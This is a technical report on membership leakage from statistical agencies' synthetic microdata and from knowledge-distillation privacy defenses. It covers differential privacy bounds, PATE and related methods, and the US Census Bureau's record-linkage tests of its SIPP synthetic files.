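# Membership leakage in statistical agencies' synthetic microdata, and what it means for distillation defenses

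## Synthetic microdata and the question of who was in the source

Synthetic microdata are artificial records about individual people or firms. A statistical agency fits a model to confidential records, such as survey answers or tax returns, and draws new records from the model, with the same columns as the originals and roughly the same patterns among them. Agencies have done this since the late 1990s, mostly to let researchers study data that the law would otherwise keep from them. The synthetic file may still reveal whose records were in the confidential data. This now matters in practice for machine learning, because some proposed privacy defenses train a model on substitute records, which could be synthetic.

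Microdata have one row per respondent, where a published table has only totals, so researchers can use them for analyses that nobody at the agency thought of. The handbook chapter *Microdata*, written for European statistical institutes, describes strong and growing demand for such files, and a conflict between users' desire for as much detail as possible and the institutes' duty to keep respondents' answers confidential. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) point out that in the United States that duty generally covers every answer, however harmless it looks. Agencies used to protect respondents with fairly light edits, such as capping very high incomes, swapping values between records, or deleting risky cells. In *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, Drechsler and Haensch (2024) argue that these edits no longer protect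 people well enough, because computing power and the amount of personal data that anyone can find or buy have both grown.

### Two proposals from 1993

In a comment published in 1993, the statistician Donald Rubin suggested a more radical approach. Survey statisticians already handled unanswered questions by multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with random draws from a model, so that the spread among the copies shows how uncertain the imputed values are. Rubin proposed treating the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing data too. The agency would pick new people from its list of the population, simulate their answers with a model fitted to the real answers, and publish several files made this way, called implicates. If the agency simulates every value of every record, the file is fully synthetic. Drechsler and Haensch note that most later work skips the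 population list and simulates all the columns.

Roderick Little made a milder proposal in the same journal issue. His paper, *Statistical analysis of masked data* (1993), treats simulated records as one way of masking data among several, next to rounding, added noise and deletion. In Little's variant the surveyed people stay in the file, and the agency replaces only the values that are sensitive or that could identify someone. Such a file is partially synthetic. Here are four invented people, and what each method might make of them:

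| Confidential records | Partially synthetic file | Fully synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 34, North, nurse, $61,000 | 34, North, nurse, $61,000 | 47, South, teacher, $55,000 |
| Ben: 51, North, teacher, $58,000 | 51, North, teacher, $58,000 | 31, North, clerk, $39,000 |
| Cara: 29, South, clerk, $37,000 | 29, South, clerk, $37,000 | 58, North, surgeon, $402,000 |
| Dev: 62, South, surgeon, $480,000 | 62, South, surgeon, *$433,000* | 38, South, nurse, $64,000 |

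In the middle column, the agency has changed only one income. The last row is still Dev's, and a colleague who knows of only one 62-year-old surgeon in the South can tell that Dev took part. The rows in the right column don't correspond to real people, and their order has no meaning. But one of them is a surgeon, and if the model took its list of occupations from these four records, that occupation must have come from Dev's record.

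The model and the sampling procedure together make up the synthesizer. Agencies often build it one column at a time, using the fact that any joint distribution splits into a chain of conditional ones:

$$f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_p) = f(x_1)\, f(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots f(x_p \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{p-1}).$$

The program draws an age, then a region for someone of that age, then an occupation given both, and so on. Each step can use an ordinary regression or a decision tree. The US Census Bureau built its synthetic business data this way, industry by industry, as Reiter describes in *Synthetic Data*.

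The US Federal Reserve Board was the first to use the idea, when it decided in 1997 to replace the riskiest dollar amounts in its Survey of Consumer Finances with simulated ones. In 2007 the Census Bureau released the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which joins a survey of household income to tax and Social Security records. OnTheMap, a Census Bureau web tool from the same decade, shows commuting patterns based on synthetic data. The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which covers American employers, came out around 2010. Germany's Institute for Employment Research released one partially synthetic wave of its survey of establishments in 2011, and in 2015 a project led by Statistics Netherlands developed synthetic practice files for the EU's survey of income and living conditions. Statistics Canada made synthetic data for a hackathon in 2020.

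Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, finds that national agencies have released few synthetic files outside their secure research environments, apart from files meant only for writing and testing code. Reiter's earlier review described the synthetic business data as downloadable, but Raab reports that the US government's synthetic files are now available only inside a secure environment.

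### Three things an outsider might learn

In 2008 and 2009 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed young people held in juvenile facilities about sexual assault there. According to its *National Survey of Youth in Custody, 2008-2009* (2013), 10,263 took part, out of a population of about 26,500. Researchers must apply for access to the restricted records and use them in a secure room in Ann Arbor. Suppose the Bureau published a protected version for everyone, and a neighbor of Sam, an invented sixteen-year-old, downloaded it.

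Identity disclosure happens if the neighbor works out which record is Sam's, which can take very few facts. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2024) uses as its test case a Polish survey of 5,000 people, in which sex, age, region and size of town were enough to single out 48% of the respondents. A fully synthetic file has no record that is Sam's, and *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Yu, 2025), a review for Statistics Canada, finds wide agreement that the risk of identity disclosure is low in such files.

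Attribute disclosure happens if the neighbor learns a fact about Sam, for instance that Sam reported an assault, even without finding Sam's record. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a dataset that reveals that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in some zip code have cancer. All ten have lost their confidentiality, even though nobody has picked out any one man's record.

Membership disclosure means learning only that Sam's record was in the source data. In this survey that alone is damaging, because everybody in it was in custody, though a neighbor who already knew about the custody would learn much less. Nearly everyone is in a full census, so learning that Sam is in one reveals almost nothing. Most surveys fall somewhere between, and experts differ in how much they worry about them. Reiter doubts that anyone could harm him by finding out that he took part in the American Community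 Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, but he accepts that a survey of people with a particular illness is different. The business database, which the Census Bureau compiles from tax files, is also different, because US law protects even the fact that an establishment filed taxes, and therefore its presence in the data.

### A test between two worlds

Resemblance is poor evidence of membership. A synthetic sixteen-year-old may look a lot like Sam only because other teenagers in the source do. Raab (2024), in *Privacy risk from synthetic data*, writes that a synthesizer should ideally reproduce the signal and leave out the noise, meaning it should keep the patterns of the population but not the quirks of the people who happened to answer. If the custody file shows that older boys in large facilities report more assaults, the neighbor can use that to make a guess about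 Sam, and the guess may even hurt him. But the neighbor could have made the same guess if Sam had never been interviewed. Jarmin and colleagues argue that such general inferences should not count as breaches of confidentiality.

Membership leakage is the difference that Sam's own record makes to the synthetic file. To test for it, a coin toss decides whether the Bureau fits its synthesizer to the source with Sam's record or to the same source without it, and the attacker receives the resulting file. A membership inference attack is any rule for guessing from that file whether Sam's record was in the source. The rule's true positive rate is the probability of guessing that Sam is a member when he is, and its false positive rate is the probability of guessing that he is a member when he is not. A rule that ignores the file has equal rates, so the gap between them measures what the attacker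 gains from the release. Attackers in these tests usually know the target's full record already, which Drechsler and Haensch call a strong assumption.

Reiter has a small example of a leaky file that fits the two worlds well. Let the source hold 1,000 people who each answered four yes-or-no questions, and let exactly one woman have answered no to all four. There are 16 possible combinations of answers. The agency draws 1,000 synthetic records at random, giving each combination the frequency it has in the source. In the world without the woman, the all-no combination has probability zero and never turns up. In the world with her, each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, and the chance that it turns up at least once is

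$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker knows that only one woman gave a particular combination of answers, and infers that she was in the source data whenever that combination appears in the synthetic file. Although every record in the file is simulated, this method detects her 63% of the time when she was in the source and never produces a false positive. With five implicates instead of one, the detection rate is above 99%.

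Removing someone who shares his answers with 199 others has almost no effect. The frequency of that combination of answers falls from 20.0% to 19.9%, and the expected number of such records in the synthetic file falls by less than one. Chance alone typically moves the actual number by about thirteen.

This unevenness makes the choice of metric matter. Suppose two attackers each try to tell 10,000 members from 10,000 non-members. The first recognizes 100 unusual members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. It is right in 10,050 of 20,000 cases, an accuracy of 50.25%, which is barely better than chance. The second has weak evidence about everyone and is right 55% of the time, for members and non-members alike. Judged by average accuracy, the second attacker looks far more dangerous.

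Suppose instead that each attacker may falsely accuse only 1 non-member in 1,000, or ten people. The first accuses the 100 he is sure of, plus a few others at random, and finds about 110 members, a true positive rate of 1.1%. The second has to discard nearly all of his hunches to stay within the limit and finds about 12 members, while blind guessing would find 10. The 100 exposed people, who were invisible in the average, now account for most of the first attacker's result. But the true positive rate is still a share of all members, so it would not reveal the exposure of a single person among the 10,000, and the tester would have to look at that person separately.

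Yu describes a common test of synthetic data in which an attacker compares known records with the synthetic file and labels someone a member if the nearest synthetic record differs by at most a set number of answers. The tester then summarizes the results as an F1 score, an average of precision (the share of people labeled members who are members) and recall (the share of members found). One group has proposed a threshold of 0.2 for this score, but Yu found no indication that the field as a whole uses it. Yu also points out that such averages understate the risk to outliers.

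### A guarantee for every person

Testing can show that one attack fails. Differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits all attacks at once. Write *M* for the whole random procedure that turns source data into a release, and let *D* and *D′* be any two source datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible releases,

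$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

One person's data can therefore raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, plus a small allowance δ. The link to membership is direct. Let *S* be all the files that would lead the attacker to accuse Sam, *D* the source with him and *D′* the source without him. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

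$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 can detect Sam's presence in the source data at most 2.7 times in 1,000. The bound holds for everyone in the data, however unusual their record. Reiter's leaky sampler, by contrast, has a true positive rate of 0.63 at a false positive rate of zero, so δ would have to be at least 0.63, however large ε is.

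The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. The UK statistics office's Data Science Campus reports in *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality* that recommended values are often between 0.01 and 1.1, but the US Census Bureau used 19.61 for the redistricting file of the 2020 census. At that value, *e* to the power ε is about 330 million, so the inequality no longer rules out even a near-perfect attack, though such an attack may not exist. Ordinary synthesizers offer no such bound. Drechsler and Haensch explain that even with a plain linear regression, one extreme record can shift the coefficients a great deal, which changes every synthetic value the agency draws.

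Differential privacy also survives any function a researcher later applies to the file, such as training a model on it, as long as no later step goes back to the confidential data. This is because any set of possible results corresponds to the set of files that lead to those results, and the inequality already covers that set of files.

That condition matters for the machine learning defenses, in which a model trained on private data labels a set of substitute records and the developer releases a second model trained on those labels. The substitutes can be private-adjacent data, meaning public or unlabeled records from the same population as the private ones, but the people in those records may have a privacy interest of their own. A developer could instead generate the substitutes with a synthesizer, but someone must first fit the synthesizer to real people's records. Can generated records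 replace private-adjacent data without exposing the people whose records were used to fit the synthesizer?

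## How distillation defenses use substitute records

A classifier usually does better on the records that trained it than on new ones, and a crude membership attack needs nothing more than that. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, trained an image classifier that was right about all of its 25,000 training images and about 67.5% of new ones. Suppose an attacker calls an image a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. He catches every member, wrongly accuses 67.5% of the non-members, and is right about 66% of the time overall. Their defense, Distillation for Membership Privacy, which they first posted in 2019, tries to close this gap by releasing a second model that never trains on the private set. It has four steps:

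1. The developer trains a teacher on the private set in the ordinary way, with no protection at all.
2. The developer runs the teacher on a pool of other records and keeps those on which its predictions are most confident. These become the reference set.
3. For each reference record, the teacher produces a soft label, which is a probability for every class (90% cat, 8% dog, 2% fox) instead of the single word "cat".
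4. A student with the same architecture trains on the reference records and their soft labels. The developer releases the student and keeps the teacher.

In the last step, the student's loss on a record *x* with soft label *y* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$L(x, y) = \sum_i y_i \log \frac{y_i}{s_i(x)},$$

where *s_i(x)* is the probability the student gives to class *i*. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so training pushes the student to imitate the teacher on the reference records, mistakes included.

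The reference records have to resemble the private ones, or their labels would teach the student little about the task. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore assume that the developer holds a second set of records from the same population, unlabeled and with no overlap with the private set. Their example is a bank that has data on huge numbers of customers, which nobody outside the bank can see, but can afford to label only a few. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same defense as needing public data, which overlooks the privacy of the customers in the unlabeled set.

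Shejwalkar and Houmansadr checked whether their attacks could identify the reference set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack was right 53.9% of the time about reference images and 51.3% of the time about private images. They conclude that the reference set faces no real risk, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the same measure, though, the reference images were slightly more exposed than the private images the defense protects.

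### Picking records the teacher is sure about

The second step measures confidence by entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. A prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11, and one of 40%, 35% and 25% has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum for three classes. The idea is that many training records support a confident prediction, so removing any one of them changes little. Near the border between two classes, a single training record can tip the balance, and the soft label then carries a trace of it.

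The formal argument compares two teachers, one trained with a given person's record and one without it. Write *p* and *p′* for their predictions on a reference record and *s* for the student's. Under an assumption about how training picks parameters, the person's effect on the odds of ending up with a particular student is, up to a constant, at most

$$\sum_{x} \left| \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, s_x) - \mathrm{KL}(p'_x \,\|\, s_x) \right|,$$

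with the sum running over the reference records. It is zero if the person makes no difference to any label. Nobody wants to retrain the teacher once per person to find such records, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use a linear approximation, in which the effect shrinks with the gradient of the teacher's loss on the reference record. The gradient tends to be small where the loss is small. Computing the loss takes a true label, which the reference records lack, and so they substitute entropy.

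That last substitution is weak because a teacher can be confident and wrong, in which case its entropy is low but its loss is high. Their proposition also requires reference records to be far from the private ones, because a teacher is also confident about records it has memorized, but their final rule ranks records by entropy alone. They also acknowledge that the quantity they reduce only resembles differential privacy, since it concerns one particular private set.

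As a rule of thumb, it works on average. In a test on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, they trained a teacher on 10,000 customers, sorted the remaining customers by entropy, and trained a separate student on each successive block of 10,000. The attack did better as the entropy rose, but so did the student, because uncertain predictions also hold more information about the task. Softening the labels likewise weakens both the attack and the student. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the photograph collection, the strongest softening they tried reduced the attack's success from 57.4% to 51.7% and the student's test accuracy from 37.3% to 12.3%.

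### Generated images in place of real ones

A hospital, for example, might have no spare patient records to use as a reference set. For such cases, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also fitted a DC-GAN to the 25,000 private images and used its output instead. A DC-GAN is an early neural image generator, trained against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The classifier in these experiments was AlexNet, an old and fairly small network.

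| Student's reference set | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense (teacher released) | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| 25,000 real images | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| 12,500 generated images | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| 25,000 generated images | 56.8% | 51.3% |
| 37,500 generated images | 57.5% | 52.1% |

With the same number of images and the same attack accuracy, using generated images instead of real ones lowered test accuracy by 8.2 points. The result was still better than that of adversarial regularization, a rival defense that trains the model against a simulated attacker, which reached 53.4% test accuracy at an attack accuracy of 51.9%. Chourasia and colleagues repeated the comparison with a bigger network and found 82.2% test accuracy with real images and 75.5% with generated ones. Both classifiers and generators have improved enormously since then, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence of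 how a current generator would perform.

Neither group tested the entropy criterion on these images. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had only 25,000 images left over, so they used them all as the reference set. Chourasia and colleagues skipped the selection because the published code did not include it.

The attack was strong. It was white-box, meaning that the attacker could inspect the model's parameters as well as its outputs (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*). The attacker also knew half of the private set, and trained a network to separate those images from known non-members. The deeper problem with the attack column is that it gives only an average, which can hide a few badly exposed records. An attacker who recognized 650 of the 25,000 private images with certainty, and called everything else a non-member, would also score 51.3%. The paper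 does not report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which would have shown whether a few records were badly exposed. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, later found that distillation barely protects some of the most exposed records, and *Leaky Students* (2026) extracts membership signals from distilled language models.

A low score may also just mean that the student learned little, since a model that has learned nothing can't leak anything. The student with 12,500 generated images had both the lowest attack accuracy and the lowest test accuracy in the table.

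### Noisy votes, and recycled private records

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is older than Distillation for Membership Privacy and protects the private data through how it labels the reference records. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) split the private set into disjoint parts and train one teacher on each. The teachers vote on a class for every reference record, PATE adds random noise to the vote counts, and the student receives only the class with the highest noisy count. Since each person is in only one part, adding or removing that person can change at most one vote. The noise hides a change of that size, which gives every label a differential privacy bound.

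PATE protects everyone only if the student's own records are public or harmless. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) keeps the same requirement. PATE also loses accuracy because each teacher gets only a slice of the data. On handwritten digits, where small slices suffice, Papernot and colleagues reached 98.0% accuracy with ε = 2.04. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried a later version on CIFAR-10, its best student reached 68.1% at an ε above 11,000, which gives no meaningful privacy protection. Their own defense reached 76.8% with the same network but has no ε.

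Knowledge cross-distillation, the method of Chourasia and colleagues, uses no outside records. It splits the private set into parts and, for each part, trains one teacher on all the others. Each teacher then labels the part it has not seen, and one student trains on all the records with these labels, optionally mixed with the true ones. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) uses much the same idea, and argues that the public dataset PATE needs is unavailable in fields such as healthcare. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 82.2% with cross-distillation and 75.5% with generated images, but the white-box attack was also right more often, 56.2% of the time compared with 52.6%.

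Cross-distillation keeps Ana's record away from the teacher that labels it. But the other teachers all trained on her record, and they label the records in the other parts. If one of those records is nearly identical to hers, its label may reflect her data. Chourasia and colleagues list duplicates and outliers among the method's limits and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

### Two routes into the student

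With generated reference records, information about a person can reach the student by two routes. The person's data affect the generator, and so which records it produces (the record route), and they also affect the teacher, and so the labels it gives those records (the label route).

The label route is easy to overlook because a generated record that reveals nothing about the private set can still receive a label that does. In the earlier example, 1,000 people answered four yes-or-no questions, and one woman answered no to all four. Suppose these people are the private set, and the teacher predicts whether someone has a certain disease. For each of the 16 combinations of answers, the teacher outputs the share of people in the private set with that combination who have the disease, or 50% if nobody gave that combination. The woman has the disease. The developer draws 1,000 reference records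 by tossing four coins for each, without looking at any real data, so the records have ε = 0.

The all-no combination appears about 62 times. The teacher labels it "100% diseased" if the woman is in the private set and "50%" if she is not. A student that imitates the teacher gives the same label to anyone who queries it. The attacker therefore detects her almost every time she is in the set and never wrongly concludes that she is, even though the substitute records contain no information about anyone. With Reiter's leaky sampler, where the leak came from the records themselves, the attacker detected her only 63% of the time.

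The entropy criterion makes this worse. If the woman is in the private set, the all-no records have zero entropy and rank first, but if she isn't, they have maximum entropy and rank last. The teacher's choice of records can therefore leak information about people in the private set, even if the generator never had access to their data. The later version of PATE also answers only some queries, but it adds noise to the choice of which queries to answer as well as to the answers.

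The student can't reveal more about Sam than the records and their labels do. Suppose an attack on the student detects Sam with a true positive rate of 30% at a false positive rate of 1%. Anyone who holds the labeled records could train the same student, run the same attack, and get the same two rates. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a message can add information about its source.

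The theorem applies only if nothing else from the confidential data enters the training. A developer who trains ten students and releases the one that scores best on the private set can leak information through that choice. The theorem also limits what the best possible attack could achieve, but the attack someone actually runs may not be the best one. Jagielski and colleagues got better results by attacking students than by attacking the labels directly, apparently because training had made the information easier to find.

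They also point out that a student can reveal no more than its teacher about the people in the teacher's training data, as long as the reference records contain no information about those people. If the records come from a generator fitted to the same people, this condition fails, and the student may expose someone the teacher had barely memorized.

### Where the generator gets its information

How much the two routes matter depends on what the developer fits the generator to.

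The DC-GAN experiment used the private set as the reference set, so no second group of people is at risk. People in the private set are exposed through both routes, because a generated image may be close to a private one, and the teacher that labels it was trained on that same private image. The attack accuracies in the table combine the two routes, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

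A developer with private-adjacent data can instead fit the generator to the reference set and give the student generated records in place of the real ones. How much leaks about people in the reference set then depends on the generator. The teacher was not trained on their records and computes its labels from the generated records, so the labels reveal nothing about them that the generated records don't. The generated records leak nothing about people in the private set unless the teacher helps choose the records. The teacher's labels can still leak as much about people in the private set as they could with real reference records.

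Distillation can also work without any real reference data by using the teacher to guide the generator. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes this data-free method. The generator starts from random noise and adjusts its images until the teacher responds to them much as it would to its training data. The student then learns from the teacher's predictions on those images. Because the teacher's parameters are the only source for both the images and the predictions, both expose people in the private set.

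The substitute images are often unrecognizable. *Privacy-Preserving Student Learning with Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation* (2024) presents the illegibility of its generated digits as evidence that using them leaks no private information. This is weak evidence about membership, which can leak through the teacher's labels even when the image is unrecognizable. Zhao and Zhang found an image that looked nothing like a private one but produced almost the same response from the teacher.

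| Generator's source | Private-set people | Reference-set people |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Record route and label route | None involved |
| Reference set | Label route, plus the record route if the teacher selects records | Record route; the labels add nothing if the teacher never saw them |
| Teacher only | Record route and label route, both through the teacher | None involved |

### How the bounds combine

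Take a generator fitted to the reference set *R*, a teacher trained on the private set *P*, and no selection by the teacher. The probability that the student receives records *x* with labels *y* splits into two factors:

$$\Pr[x, y \mid P, R] = \Pr[x \mid R] \cdot \Pr[y \mid x, P].$$

Removing a person from the reference set changes only the first factor. If the generator is ε_R-differentially private with respect to that set, the removal can multiply or divide this factor, and therefore the whole product, by at most *e* to the power ε_R. The same bound applies to the student, because it is computed from *x* and *y*. A developer can therefore promise every reference person a definite limit on exposure without restricting the teacher.

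Removing a person from the private set changes only the second factor, which does not contain ε_R. With an ordinary teacher, nothing limits this change, as the coin-toss example showed for a generator with ε = 0. A differentially private generator therefore solves the problem that private-adjacent data creates but does not protect the people in the private set. To protect them, the developer also has to limit each person's effect on the labels, for instance with PATE's noisy votes, which would give the second factor its own bound, ε_L.

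If the generator was fitted to the private set, both factors depend on the same person. Removing that person can change the first by a factor of *e* to the power ε_G, where ε_G is the generator's bound, and the second by *e* to the power ε_L. The product can then change by

$$e^{\varepsilon_G} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_L} = e^{\varepsilon_G + \varepsilon_L}.$$

The two values add under the basic composition rule, and so do the small allowances δ. OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project, gives this rule alongside the definition in its teaching material. The label bound has to hold for every possible set of records, because the records now depend on the person too.

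The two ε values also add for anyone who is in both the private set and the reference set. Suppose the generator has ε_R = 1, the labels have ε_L = 2, and the attacker falsely accuses 1 non-member in 1,000. The attacker can then detect someone who is only in the reference set at most 2.7 times in 1,000, someone who is only in the private set at most 7.4 times, and someone who is in both at most 20 times. A bank that splits its customers into labeled and unlabeled groups should therefore check that nobody has an account in both.

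When the teacher guides the generator, training the teacher with differential privacy can cover both the generated records and the labels. Both are computed from the protected teacher, so its ε applies to them and to anything derived from them. Their privacy losses don't need to be added together, even though both depend on the same person's data.

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, get a similar effect with an unprotected teacher. In each round, the program uses the teacher's predictions on the generated images to compute a correction to the student's predictions. It scales the correction to a fixed size, so that no person in the private data can change it by more than a known amount, and adds noise. The student trains on the noisy result and, instead of the teacher, guides the generator. One (ε,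 δ) bound covers both the student and the generator.

At ε = 1, the student reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the teacher. Accuracy was lower for identifying gender from photographs of faces, at 73.7% with ε = 1 and 91.2% with ε = 10, compared with 93.5% for the teacher. The method also has a mode that protects only labels. This mode provides label differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that generally does not hide whether a person's record was in the data.

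The two bounds grow differently with the size of the reference set. Once a developer has fitted a differentially private generator, generating a million records causes no more privacy loss than generating ten. But every noisy vote uses the private set again, so the loss grows with each label. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, each label has an ε of 0.1, so 1,000 labels would come to 100 by simple addition. A sharper composition theorem lowers the total to about 26 if a δ of one in a million is allowed. Their own analysis, which counts less privacy loss for a label when nearly all the teachers agree, lowers it to 8.19. The privacy budget therefore limits how many generated records a developer can label, but not how many it can generate.

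All of this assumes the generator has an ε. A developer who uses an ordinary synthesizer has no ε for the record route and must instead test the generated records for leakage, as the statistical agencies did with theirs.

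## What agencies tested before release

US Census Bureau staff tested successive versions of one such file, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, in 2006, 2010 and 2015 to see whether an intruder could trace a synthetic record back to the person it came from. The tests were for identity disclosure, but the results also give some idea of how much personal information remains after synthesis.

The file combines answers to the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) with the respondents' earnings histories and Social Security benefits. The Census Bureau calls the confidential version the Gold Standard File. Most of the survey answers had already been published without names. An intruder who could match synthetic records to that older public file would learn more about its respondents, and might then look for their names elsewhere. Abowd, Hawala and colleagues (2006), in *Testing Disclosure Risk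 in the proposed SIPP-IRS-SSA Public Use Files*, tried this matching and reported the results to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which decides whether a file is safe to release.

### Tracing records to their sources

The 2006 file had one row for each person in the Gold Standard File. In every row the synthesizer kept a few real values, such as sex, marital status and type of Social Security benefit. It drew the rest from models that took the person's other data into account. Some of these draws had to stay close to the real values, with a birth date within a year and a monthly benefit within $50 (Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto, 2006, *Final Report to the Social Security Administration*). Each synthetic row therefore came from one real record, and the staff kept a hidden identifier that linked the two.

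The staff began by blocking, which means comparing only records that agree on the values the synthesizer had left unchanged. Sex and marital status gave eight groups, ranging from 70,814 married men to 2,815 widowed men. Comparing every pair in the big groups would have taken too long, so the staff divided the groups into segments, of about 10,000 people each in the distance test described below. They used the hidden identifier to keep each synthetic record in the same segment as its source. A real intruder could not do that and would have to search many more wrong candidates.

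The first linking method, probabilistic linkage, gives each pair of records a score. Let *m* be the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and *u* the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. The field then adds

$$\ln\frac{m}{u} \text{ if it agrees, and } \ln\frac{1-m}{1-u} \text{ if it does not.}$$

Among married people, for example, the education category agreed in 33.0% of true pairs and 24.1% of false ones. Agreement on education added only 0.31 points to a pair's score, and disagreement subtracted 0.12. The software summed the points over 18 fields and chose the pair with the highest total as the best match.

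The second method measures distance over 163 survey variables. If *a* and *b* are the values in two records from files *A* and *B*, the squared Mahalanobis distance between them is

$$d(a,b) = (a-b)^{\top}\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)\bigr]^{-1}(a-b).$$

The matrix in brackets describes how synthetic values usually differ from the real ones. Inverting it gives more weight to variables that the synthesizer reproduces closely than to those it changes a lot, and it keeps correlated variables from being counted twice. Computing the covariance term requires knowing which real and synthetic records belong together, so the staff also tried three simpler distances that an outsider could use.

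### The 2006 results

Probabilistic linkage found the right source for 4,418 of 134,662 married people, or 3.28%, and for 3.21% of single people. Matching by full Mahalanobis distance found the right source for 1.09% of people overall and for 2.91% of widowed men, the group matched most often. The staff also averaged each person's values over all 16 implicates, which again required the hidden identifier. That raised the match rate, but it stayed below 5%.

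A Euclidean distance with all variables on the same scale gave the highest overall rate in the distance test, 1.20%. An outsider could compute this distance, but not with the helpful segments.

Small changes to the attack greatly affected its match rate. In the final report by Abowd and colleagues, dated eleven days before the memo to the board, the same linkage software was right at most 1.2% of the time in any segment. That version gave credit only for exact agreement. The later version gave full credit to birth dates less than a year apart, which is how close the synthesizer had to keep them, and the match rate nearly tripled, though other changes may have contributed. Abowd and colleagues had already written in the earlier report that an intruder with equally good software "cannot possibly obtain better results".

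Birth date dominated the new score, adding up to 14.1 points for married people, while the other 17 fields together could add only about 3.0. The 14.1 figure comes from an estimate that two different people's birth dates agree one time in a million. That estimate can't be right, because the rule counts any two dates less than a year apart as agreeing. Even the improved attack was therefore probably not the best one available.

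### What the review board required

The board had two criteria for partially synthetic files. First, with the best available matching technology, true matches should not make up too large a share of the file, though the board set no numerical limit. Second, an intruder should have good reason to doubt any match he found. The board originally proposed about one true match for every false one, so that the intruder would be wrong half the time. In the 2015 version, no more than about half of the best matches should be true.

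Abowd and colleagues thought the original version of the second criterion was too easy to pass. Their method named a best match for everybody, so most matches were bound to be wrong, and only about three were true for every hundred that were false. They therefore also checked the runners-up, and found that among married people the second-best candidate was the true source 1.32% of the time and the third-best 1.16%. An intruder looking at the top three would have only slight reason to prefer the first.

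This is fairly reassuring evidence about identity. Even with the staff's inside knowledge, the intruder would be wrong about 97 times in 100, and he would still have to find a name. However, both criteria concern the average match, and an intruder could act on only the highest-scoring matches. The staff did not report how often those were right, so the tests could have missed a small group of easily traced people.

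### Compared with guessing

The memos compare the match rates with the board's limits but not with chance. In a segment of 10,000 people, a random guess finds the right source 0.01% of the time, so a match rate of 1.09% is about 109 times what chance would give. Matching by Mahalanobis distance correctly traced about 2,900 of the 263,793 people, while random guessing would have traced about 26.

The table shows the same calculation for all three tests of the file, each using the full Mahalanobis distance and one implicate. The chance rates and ratios were calculated for this report from the Bureau's published match rates and segment sizes.

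| Test and group | Correct best matches | By chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, everyone | 1.09% | 0.010% | 109 |
| 2006, widowed men | 2.91% | 0.036% | 82 |
| 2010, couples | 0.54% | 0.010% | 54 |
| 2010, single women | 0.14% | 0.010% | 14 |
| 2010, single men | 0.19% | 0.010% | 19 |
| 2015, couples | 0.26% | 0.009% | 28 |
| 2015, single women | 0.08% | 0.010% | 8 |
| 2015, single men | 0.06% | 0.010% | 6 |

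The widowed men have a lower ratio than the whole file because they formed a single small segment, where guessing is easier. Probabilistic linkage can't go in the table because the memo does not give the size of the segments used in probabilistic linkage.

The 2015 figures come from Benedetto and Stinson (2015), who tested version 6.0 of the file in *Disclosure Review Board Memo*. They report that the method traced about 0.1% of single people and 0.3% of couples, and conclude that the release would not threaten anyone's identity. By then the file covered 783,781 people, and the only real values left in it were sex and the link between spouses. The test favored the intruder, who received summaries of the confidential earnings and benefit records as well as the survey answers. Even so, the method traced only about 200 of some 244,000 single women. But guessing would have traced 24, and the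 difference is too large to be due to chance.

The ratios fell over time, though they are not strictly comparable. The later tests put both spouses in one row, which gives the linker more information to match on, and the lists of variables also changed. Still, every version leaked some information specific to individual records.

### When the intruder knows the earnings

The 2010 test of version 5.0 included a harder case in which the intruder also knew each person's full earnings history. With most distance measures, the match rate stayed below 1%. With plain Euclidean distance on unscaled variables, it was 4.2% for couples, 8.1% for single women and 7.5% for single men, about 420 to 830 times the rate expected by chance.

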